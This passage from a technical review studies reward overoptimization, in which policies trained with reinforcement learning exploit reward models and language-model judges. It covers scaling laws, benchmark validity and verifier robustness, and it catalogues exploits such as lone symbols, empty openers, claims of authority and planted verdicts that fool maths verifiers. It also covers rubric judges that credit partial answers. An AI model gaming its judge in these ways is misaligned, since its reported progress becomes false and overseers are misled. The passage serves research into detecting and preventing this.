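d = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
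| Gain in quality at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt. A developer using best-of-n with this judge might go past the peak but would hardly ever end up below the starting policy.

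For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats. If a better judge lowers β by a tenth, to 0.36, the peak moves to 35 nats and the gain there rises to 2.1. This small improvement in β therefore delays the peak by 75% measured in KL, or about a third measured in steps, but raises the best achievable quality by only about a fifth.

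Plotting true quality against KL divergence exaggerates the difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted it against the judge's score instead, the two curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, and the coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted reward models of every size. Early improvement was therefore about the same across sizes, but it lasted longer with larger reward models.

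More preference data also raised true quality and reduced exploitation, though α and β changed less regularly with data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data improved true quality substantially, but going through the same data four times left it unchanged.

True quality peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training because it started out better.

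A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off either. At every penalty strength, true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty affected quality only by stopping the policy earlier. At the same distance, policies trained with the penalty scored higher with the judge but had no measurable gain in true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

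A newer experiment fits their account. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty throughout. In one run, true quality peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed level. The judge's score kept rising. Wang, Du and colleagues measure exploitation as the share of the judge's gain that the gold standard does not confirm:

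1 − (gain in gold score) / (gain in judge's score)

This share rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at the end of that run. Across the four pairings of policy and reward model, it ended between 0.41 and 0.66. True quality never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak, so checking only for a fall in true quality would have revealed almost nothing wrong with these runs, even though around half of the apparent progress was false.

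Fresh labels ought to help more than a penalty. Suppose developers split a run into k rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain becomes

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise the gain at d ≈ 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from their formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

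### What more preference data buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found the regular relation to data that Gao and colleagues had missed. The best gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min{ln M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons that trained the reward model and K is the KL that the policy may spend.

They derive this from a simple model. Every possible answer has a true quality drawn from a bell curve with spread s, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

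s √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

This formula contains two limits. If the starting policy produces answers without regard to quality, a policy that moves K nats away from it can gain at most s√(2K), however good the judge is. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the judge has no information about any others. It can at most find the best of those 2pM, which lies about s√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average when quality follows a bell curve.

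With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, for example, the data limit is ln 201, or 5.3 nats. Moving the policy past that limit brings no further gain and gives it more room to exploit the judge. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 7.6 nats and increase the largest possible gain by about 20%.

In the proof, the judge scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer it has no evidence about gets an average score. Expected true quality then always equals the expected score. It levels off when the data run out, but it never falls. Scarce data alone therefore doesn't produce the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured. For quality to fall, a reward model must also give high scores to unfamiliar answers without evidence, as in the example of length.

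Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true quality that best-of-n reached with each judge on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. A straight line in √ln M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. When they added noise that changed a third of the labels, the line still accounted for 95% to 96%.

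The fit rules out faster growth more firmly than it establishes the exact formula. For the smallest judges under best-of-n with exact labels, a line in √M explained only 80% of the variation and a line in M only 57%, but a line in ln M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the proposed √ln M law (99.2%). The proposed law was clearly better than ln M only for the two larger sizes.

Either way, returns diminish sharply. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M from 2.53 to 3.55. By the fitted line, an equal further gain in true quality would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

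Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they never updated a policy. They added data only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the law may not hold if someone collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

Wang, Du and colleagues found that more training data also reduces the false part of the gain. At best-of-64, the share of the gain that the gold standard did not confirm averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

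### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor guide

Most developers can't practically measure such a curve for every reward model they consider, so they usually look at accuracy on a benchmark, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the better answer the higher score. Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence for a related shortcut, comparing models' loss on held-out answer pairs. Reward models with the same loss seemed about equally robust, whatever mix of model size and training data had produced it. However, those held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, which is rarely true of the pairs in a public benchmark.

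Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 publicly available reward models on maths problems, where an answer checker can supply true quality. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to two sets of results, selecting answers once by true quality (curve f) and once by the reward model (curve g). Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under f:

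γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f

A reward model that selects as well as the checker has γ = 0. Reward models with a low γ tended to produce better policies under reinforcement learning, and γ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in policy quality (r² > 0.7). But finding γ took more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model.

Kim and colleagues therefore built 16 versions of a benchmark from the same maths problems and checked how well each one predicted γ. These are five of them, with one of the two policies they used:

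| Right answers | Wrong answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| one, written by a human | one, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| one, written by a human | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| three, from various models | three, from various models | 0.94 |

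The top row copies the maths part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and its scores are almost useless for predicting γ. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could pass the test by recognizing style. In the bottom row, a reward model gets credit only if it ranks all three right answers above all three wrong ones. This is closer to what optimization does to a judge, since one overrated wrong answer is enough to fail.

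The benchmark versions that best predicted γ were still not the best at predicting training results. Versions with an r² near 0.9 for γ had about 0.74 for quality after reinforcement learning, while some with a weaker link to γ exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues point out that γ depends on the optimization method, and they measured it under best-of-n. They suggest using γ to check benchmarks without making it the target.

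Accuracy had limited value in other studies too. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, predict best-of-n results well. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

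Experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues show that equally accurate reward models can favor different flaws. They trained one reward model based on Qwen and one based on Llama on comparisons from the same pool until both reached 79.8% accuracy on held-out pairs. Neither could check facts. The Qwen judge gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before training. The Llama judge gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained against it invented details much less often but left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

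The two judges were exploited about equally overall. With the Qwen policy, 41% of the gain from the Qwen judge and 43% of the gain from the Llama judge did not appear under the gold standard. With the Llama policy, which started out weaker, the shares were 61% and 66%. Judges scored a policy from their own model family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but were no easier for that policy to exploit.

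### Judges that never trained on preference data

Anyone with a gold standard and a measure of KL can plot the same two curves for a prompted judge. Text judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned show the same rise and fall in true quality. But a flawed judge may not produce that shape. Wahi cites an analysis of selection among sampled answers in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which answers the judge gets wrong.

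The trends in α and β are harder to apply to prompted judges. A prompted judge has no M, so the law of Aouad and colleagues can't be used to predict how far a policy can safely move against it. Gao and colleagues found their trend with size in reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, while a prompted judge gets its ability from other training. A larger prompted judge may well resist exploitation for longer, but these experiments can't show that.

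The idea that judges fail on unfamiliar answers partly applies to prompted judges. They have no preference data for a policy to move away from, yet the prompted 72-billion-parameter judge in Zhao and colleagues' run still accepted empty openers. That run also looked very different from a smooth curve. When one flaw takes over within a few dozen steps, as it did in several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a formula fitted to earlier steps would probably not predict it.

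Accuracy may be no better a guide to reward models that write out their reasons. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of such models on one benchmark correlated only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with them (r = 0.37). A score that also took account of whether the reasons were sound correlated strongly (r = 0.95). Part of this difference may come from the choice of judges, because their accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

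A prompted judge is also hard to compare with a reward model on Gao and colleagues' graph. Their reward models were trained on the gold model's verdicts, so any disagreement with the gold model is a failure of learning. A prompted judge follows instructions that may define a good answer differently than the gold model does. Its curve could peak early because of that difference, even if the policy has exploited nothing.

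## Prompted judges compared with fine-tuned ones

Maths problems with known answers give the fairest comparison between prompted and fine-tuned judges, because both must then decide whether an answer matches the reference. Papers on maths training call such a judge a verifier. Results so far are mixed. Fine-tuning made one verifier much easier to exploit than the model it started from, but another fine-tuned verifier resisted exploitation in both sets of experiments that trained policies against it.

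### Why fine-tuning could help or hurt

Developers fine-tune a judge on thousands of graded answers, so it should make fewer mistakes on similar answers. They can also include answers that fooled an earlier judge, labelled as wrong.

Fine-tuning may improve a judge on answers like those in its training data and make it worse at everything else. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a test of judges on hard questions, notes that fine-tuned judges tend to do well on benchmarks but often struggle with unfamiliar tasks. This matters because training a policy moves it towards answers that are unfamiliar to the judge.

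Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, saw something like this in scalar reward models with 2 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on one preference dataset and optimized a policy on prompts from another, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold score fell under best-of-n with one published defence against exploitation, and under reinforcement learning with another. A reward model that also learned to predict separate ratings, such as helpfulness and verbosity, did better than both. However, the gold model was trained on the second dataset, so part of the fall may only mean that the datasets disagree about what makes a good answer.

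Many comparisons also mix the effect of training with the effect of size. Developers tend to prompt a large model and fine-tune a small one, because a small judge takes less compute to run on every answer. Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to fool a prompted judge with 72 billion parameters, while Lyu and colleagues tested fine-tuned verifiers with 0.5 to 1.5 billion. The most informative experiments therefore compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

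### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared prompted judges with fine-tuned ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They wanted to use a model as the judge because rule-based verifiers can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the reference has π/4. On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, a widely used rule-based verifier rejected 5% to 6% of correct answers on three sets of maths problems, 12% on a harder set and 53% on general science questions.

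In their set-up, the rules check each answer first, and the model grades only the answers the rules reject. An answer earns the reward if either accepts it. This recovers right answers that the rules miss, but it doesn't protect against exploitation. An exploit is a wrong answer, so the rules nearly always reject it, and the reward then depends on the model alone.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o marked the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems, and these marks served as the gold standard. On a separate sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o's marks agreed closely with those of two human markers (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

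The untuned judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. To fine-tune it, Huang and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter model answer 1,000 maths problems eight times each, and had GPT-4o mark the answers. The small model then wrote its own judgments of these answers. Huang and colleagues kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's marks, removed duplicates, and trained the small model on the remaining 20,000 or so to produce R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B.

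On answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) from 0.68 to 0.73. The table shows how well the trained policies did on separate tests. General-verifier is another team's fine-tuned verifier, also with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training problems | Rules alone | With untuned judge | With R1-Distill-Verifier | With general-verifier | Onset with R1-Distill-Verifier |
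|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 | about step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 58.7 | – | 55.5 | 60.6 | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | – | 35.9 | 45.0 | about step 200 |

With R1-Distill-Verifier, the judge's reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's marks on all three sets. On DeepScaleR, GPT-4o's marks then fell steeply, and the policy ended up writing single symbols or long runs of meaningless text. The maths scores leave out this collapse because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, but the fine-tuned judge still produced a worse policy than the untuned judge did. On the science questions, the policy finished slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

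Fine-tuning also improved accuracy less in practice than it first appeared to. Once the rules had accepted the easy cases, the complete system on DeepScaleR recognized 96.8% of right answers with the untuned judge and 97.3% with the fine-tuned one, while precision fell slightly, from 98.6% to 98.3%. The fine-tuned judge was also much less stable.

Huang and colleagues trained against the untuned judge only on DeepScaleR, so their direct comparison rests on one pair of runs. Lyu and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a smaller policy and no rule-based checks before the judge. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 0.979 against 0.933 for its base model. But it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems and an empty reasoning opener on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. Lyu and colleagues also trained three starting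 policies on hard problems against each judge. All three came to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, and only one came to exploit the base model.

Both judges scored the same three policies, so the policies' propensity to exploit can't explain the difference. If a policy writes the lone symbol in 4% of its answers, the symbol earns about 6.5 rewards a step from the fine-tuned verifier and 1.3 from the verifier's base model. In the main runs, no exploit that started below 1.92 rewards a step took hold.

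A judge can become more accurate and easier to fool at the same time because accuracy tests contain hardly any empty answers. Lyu and colleagues' untaught policy wrote only 19. If a judge went from rejecting all 19 to accepting them, its accuracy on that policy's responses would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

The repeat used the same two judges, so it confirms the result for this pair but doesn't show how often fine-tuning causes such harm. Its policies had also learned the exploits beforehand, whereas Huang and colleagues' policy found them without help.

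### The prompt differed too

The two judges differed in what they were shown as well as in fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned verifiers the problem, the reference and the answer. They gave untuned judges only the reference and the answer, to keep them from overthinking, and Lyu and colleagues did the same.

Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question can matter a great deal. They measured how often two prompted judges accepted ten kinds of empty answer, with and without the question in the prompt:

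| Test questions | 72B judge, with question | 72B judge, without | 7B judge, with question | 7B judge, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| Harder school maths (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| College subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Open-domain reasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

One plausible reason is that a judge that sees the question can start to solve it and then credit the policy with the solution. Without the question, it can only compare two strings. Whatever the reason, the gap between the fine-tuned verifier's 63% and its base model's 13% may be partly due to this difference in prompts. Showing the question to the base model, or hiding it from the fine-tuned one, would separate the effect of the prompt from that of fine-tuning.

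The same model can give very different results as a prompted judge, depending on the test. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 66.8% of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers, averaged over five sets of questions, but only 1.2% of Huang and colleagues' empty answers, averaged over 13 kinds. Huang and colleagues' prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The empty answers also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these changes. A prompted judge's FPR depends on the prompt as much as the model, and a developer can change the prompt without any training.

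Even when the question was left out, the large judge accepted half the empty answers on open-domain reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also warn that judging general reasoning often requires the question, so they recommend leaving it out only in maths.

### A fine-tuned verifier that held up

xVerify is a family of fine-tuned verifiers that give their verdict directly, without writing out any reasoning. Huang and colleagues submitted wrong answers of known kinds to it and to other verifiers on 471 maths problems. The table gives the share that each accepted, by kind. The 0.5B in xVerify's name makes it the smallest of the four.

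| Kind of exploit | Untuned 1.5B judge | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | General-verifier | xVerify-0.5B-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| Claim with a missing proof | 25.5% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 0.4% |
| Symbols only | 23.6% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% |
| Meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.2% |
| Verdict wrapped in markup | 13.6% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
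| Planted verdict | 5.3% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter judge made it more vulnerable to five of these six kinds but halved its acceptance of meaningless text. Even so, meaningless text was one of the two things the policy used against it. Rates for a whole kind can mislead, because a policy usually settles on a few particular strings. Lyu and colleagues found that a single string's FPR could differ from its kind's average by up to 67 percentage points. In the table, acceptance of symbols rises only from 23.6% to 29.5%, but acceptance of the one symbol they tested rose from 13% to 63%.

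xVerify's low rates carried over to training. Huang and colleagues trained their policy on DeepScaleR with the 3-billion-parameter version as the model behind the rules. The judge's reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, was still at its highest at step 550, about a hundred steps after the policy had begun to exploit R1-Distill-Verifier. It reached 21.7, compared with 20.4 for the policy trained with the untuned judge.

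Lyu and colleagues used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of xVerify as the only source of reward in six runs, and no policy came to exploit it. It accepted each of their 14 empty answers on at most 0.4% of problems. At that rate, an exploit that makes up 4% of a policy's answers earns a reward about once every 24 steps. Unlike the untuned judge, xVerify saw the question, so a judge can see the question without being easy to fool.

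xVerify can hardly owe its resistance to being a better judge of ordinary answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, its smallest version had a recall of 0.62, the same as R1-Distill-Verifier's, with a precision of 0.79 against 0.73. General-verifier was well ahead of both, with 0.86 and 0.90, and still accepted more than a fifth of the claims of authority.

Prompted judges vary just as widely. Lyu and colleagues audited two large Qwen models from 2026 with the same prompt. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an empty reasoning opener on 1.5%, a single word of agreement on 0.4%, and none of the other exploits. An untuned judge can therefore come close to xVerify on these tests. However, Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B, because they calculated that even the exploits their taught policies used most often would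 earn less than 0.17 rewards a step from it.

### Verdict form, training data and bad answers

Huang and colleagues think xVerify resists exploitation because it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning first. When a judge writes text before deciding, the policy can influence that text. For example, an answer that opens with a claim of authority can lead the judge to repeat the claim in its reasoning and then agree with it. Huang and colleagues add that training on verdicts alone focuses the judge on separating right from wrong, while training on whole explanations also teaches it irrelevant features of style.

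This may well be part of the explanation, but giving a direct verdict isn't enough to make a judge robust. The prompted 72-billion-parameter judge gave its verdicts directly and still accepted two thirds of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers. xVerify and R1-Distill-Verifier also learned from very different data. *xVerify (2025)* describes training on several language models' answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o and human annotators labelled and checked those answers over several rounds. R1-Distill-Verifier learned from one strong model's answers to 1,000 problems, so it had little chance to see what a weak or failing policy writes.

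The accuracy figures suggest that this training could also have done harm by making the judge accept answers more readily, including answers unlike any in its training. On all DeepScaleR answers, including those that the rules accept, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 77% to 89% and left its precision almost unchanged. Nearly all the improvement came from accepting right answers that it used to reject. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the added question in the prompt could have had the same effect.

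Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, collected training data for their fine-tuned judge from a policy while it was learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 questions in school maths and college subjects, with the prompted 72-billion-parameter model as judge, and saved every answer and verdict. The resulting 160,000 examples included the badly formatted answers that a policy writes during training. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce the verdicts, a method called distillation.

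Zhao and colleagues tested this distilled judge and trained their own version of it. They took 20,000 of the same training examples, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step answer to each question, and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduces a solution without starting it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the training data, and retrained the judge. None of the sentences matched the empty answers they used for testing.

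| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Same 7B model, distilled from the 72B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Same 7B model, with cut-off answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Here fine-tuning had the opposite effect from the one it had on R1-Distill-Verifier. The distilled judge accepted less than a tenth as many empty answers as its base model. It also accepted far fewer than the teacher judge that supplied its labels, so it had not picked up the teacher's tendency to accept them. Perhaps empty answers were so rare among the 160,000 examples that none showed the teacher accepting one.

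Adding the cut-off answers improved the judge further. The last two judges in the table share a base model and their first 160,000 examples, so the difference between them is good evidence that bad examples help. The added sentences were all openings of solutions, yet the retrained judge also rejected bare punctuation more often. This protection is broader than a rule that blocks one known exploit, which delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps in Lyu and colleagues' runs. The extra wrong answers didn't make the judge too strict. Its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a hard public test of verifiers and fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on an easier one.

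The distilled judge was somewhat weaker outside the subjects it had trained on, as sceptics expect. It accepted at most 0.1% of the empty answers on maths and college subjects, which were in its training, but 5.2% on open-domain reasoning, which was not. Its base model accepted 15.2% on open-domain reasoning, so training still helped with unfamiliar questions, though less. With the cut-off answers added, the distilled judge's rate on open-domain reasoning fell to 0.7%.

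All these rates come from a fixed list of empty answers, so they show that retraining fixed the weaknesses researchers already knew about. A policy in training might find others.

### One policy, trained against each kind of judge

The reasons developers give for preferring one kind of judge concern cost and coverage more than exploitation. According to Huang and colleagues, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 both trained on maths with rule-based verifiers. Su and colleagues, some of them at Tencent, used models as judges because rules could check only 60.3% of their maths problems and 45.4% of their multi-subject questions. They distilled a large judge into a small one to get most of the benefit at lower cost, and they mention an earlier maths reward model that needed 800,000 training examples. *Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* trains a language model as a judge with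 reinforcement learning and uses it to reward the policy, so that one method can cover tasks with and without reference answers.

Su and colleagues trained the same policy against a prompted 72-billion-parameter judge and against a 7-billion-parameter judge distilled from it. The policy reached 62.7% on maths with the prompted judge and 62.5% with the distilled one. With an untuned 7-billion-parameter judge, it reached 58.8%. Fine-tuning the smaller judge therefore improved the policy's score by 3.7 points, which nearly closed the gap with the larger judge.

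The marker in these tests was the same 72-billion-parameter model used as the prompted judge, so any exploit that worked on the judge would have raised the test score too. The policy can't have fully exploited it, though. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the same model accepted about 90% of the policy's empty replies, and a policy in that state would have scored far above 62.7%. A smaller amount of exploitation could have gone unnoticed.

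Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a similar comparison with a scalar reward model and used human raters as the gold standard. The policy summarized Reddit posts, and it, the prompted judge and the reward model all came from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. In one arm, the judge rated each new summary from 1 to 10, and the rating was the reward. In the other, the same judge compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model trained on its choices supplied the reward.

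People preferred summaries from the policy trained directly against the prompted judge over those from the policy trained against the reward model 60% of the time. Both policies also beat the starting model, which had only learned to imitate human summaries. The prompted-judge policy won 74% of those comparisons, and the reward-model policy won 68%.

Lee and colleagues had expected a trained reward model to become less accurate as the policy's answers grew less like those the reward model was trained on. This can't happen to a prompted judge.

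The result fits their expectation but doesn't establish it. The reward model could have been a poor copy of the judge from the start, and rating one summary is a different task from choosing between two. A preference between finished policies also doesn't show when any exploitation began. The policy trained with the reward model may have passed its peak and begun to decline, or it may have learned more slowly.

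## Larger judges compared with smaller ones

A larger judge could delay exploitation, make it less severe or prevent it. A short run can't show whether exploitation was prevented or only delayed, and a judge that lasts longer may eventually be exploited just as badly as a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues found that true quality kept rising for longer when the scalar reward model was larger. The evidence on judges that answer in text is harder to interpret, mostly because the larger judge usually also differs from the smaller one in age, model family or training.

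### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights, and the judge marked each criterion as met or not met. All the weights were positive, so the reward was

reward = (weight of the criteria marked as met) / (weight of all criteria)

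An answer that met criteria worth 5 and 2 points but missed one worth 3 earned 0.7.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which costs much more to run. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so the experiment compares judges by strength more than by size. The gold standard was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

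Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models judged unmet. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, where the policy scored 0.214 before training.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
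| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's score levelled off, and the policy lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain after step 200. The policy exploited the strong judge much less, and the best policy from that run was better than the best from the weak judge's. Some exploitation remained, as the panel still rejected at least 15% of new credits throughout. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the strong judge had hardly fallen when the run ended, so it is unclear whether the strong judge avoided a decline or only delayed it.

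The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. Once a policy stops improving, it earns fewer new credits legitimately, so the judge's ordinary mistakes account for a larger share of the new credits. But the gap between the judge's reward and the panel's also kept growing, so the policy was still gaining undeserved reward. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern against GPT-4o-mini. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher.

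The gap between the two judges is smaller when they are compared with human experts instead of the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges and the panel models with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. gpt-oss-120b therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel models did. Part of its close agreement with the panel may arise because newer language models read rubrics in similar ways. If so, comparison with the panel would make GPT-4o-mini look worse than it is. This check is indirect, however, because the experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models to different questions. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each combination only once.

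### The same mistakes, less often

Across the four runs, the two judges wrongly credited 53,447 criteria by the panel's standard. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them, such as a drug without its dose.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
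- In 29.4%, the answer covered the right topic but did not make the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues think this suggests that the errors come from grading by rubric rather than from one model's blind spots. The method may exaggerate the similarity, because GPT-5.4 was told to leave out all subject matter and describe only the logical structure of each error, and because both judges graded the same kinds of criteria.

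Answers that partly meet a criterion are common from the start, unlike the empty answers that fooled judges in maths. That would explain why the weak judge's exploitation rate was already high at the first check.

A developer who can only afford a weak judge may still be able to stop near the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric:

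gap = average per token of [ln P(answer without rubric) − ln P(answer with rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write when shown it. Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, it came closest to zero in mid-training and then stalled or widened, while the reward kept rising. In all four runs, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The measure needs no second judge, but it relies on the rubric being sound, so it can't reveal faults in the rubric.

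### Faults that the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original and final policies in the medical run with the strong judge. With the rubric, the models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were as follows.

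| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and less than 9% to criteria that rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria for containing something that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for avoiding something fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims.

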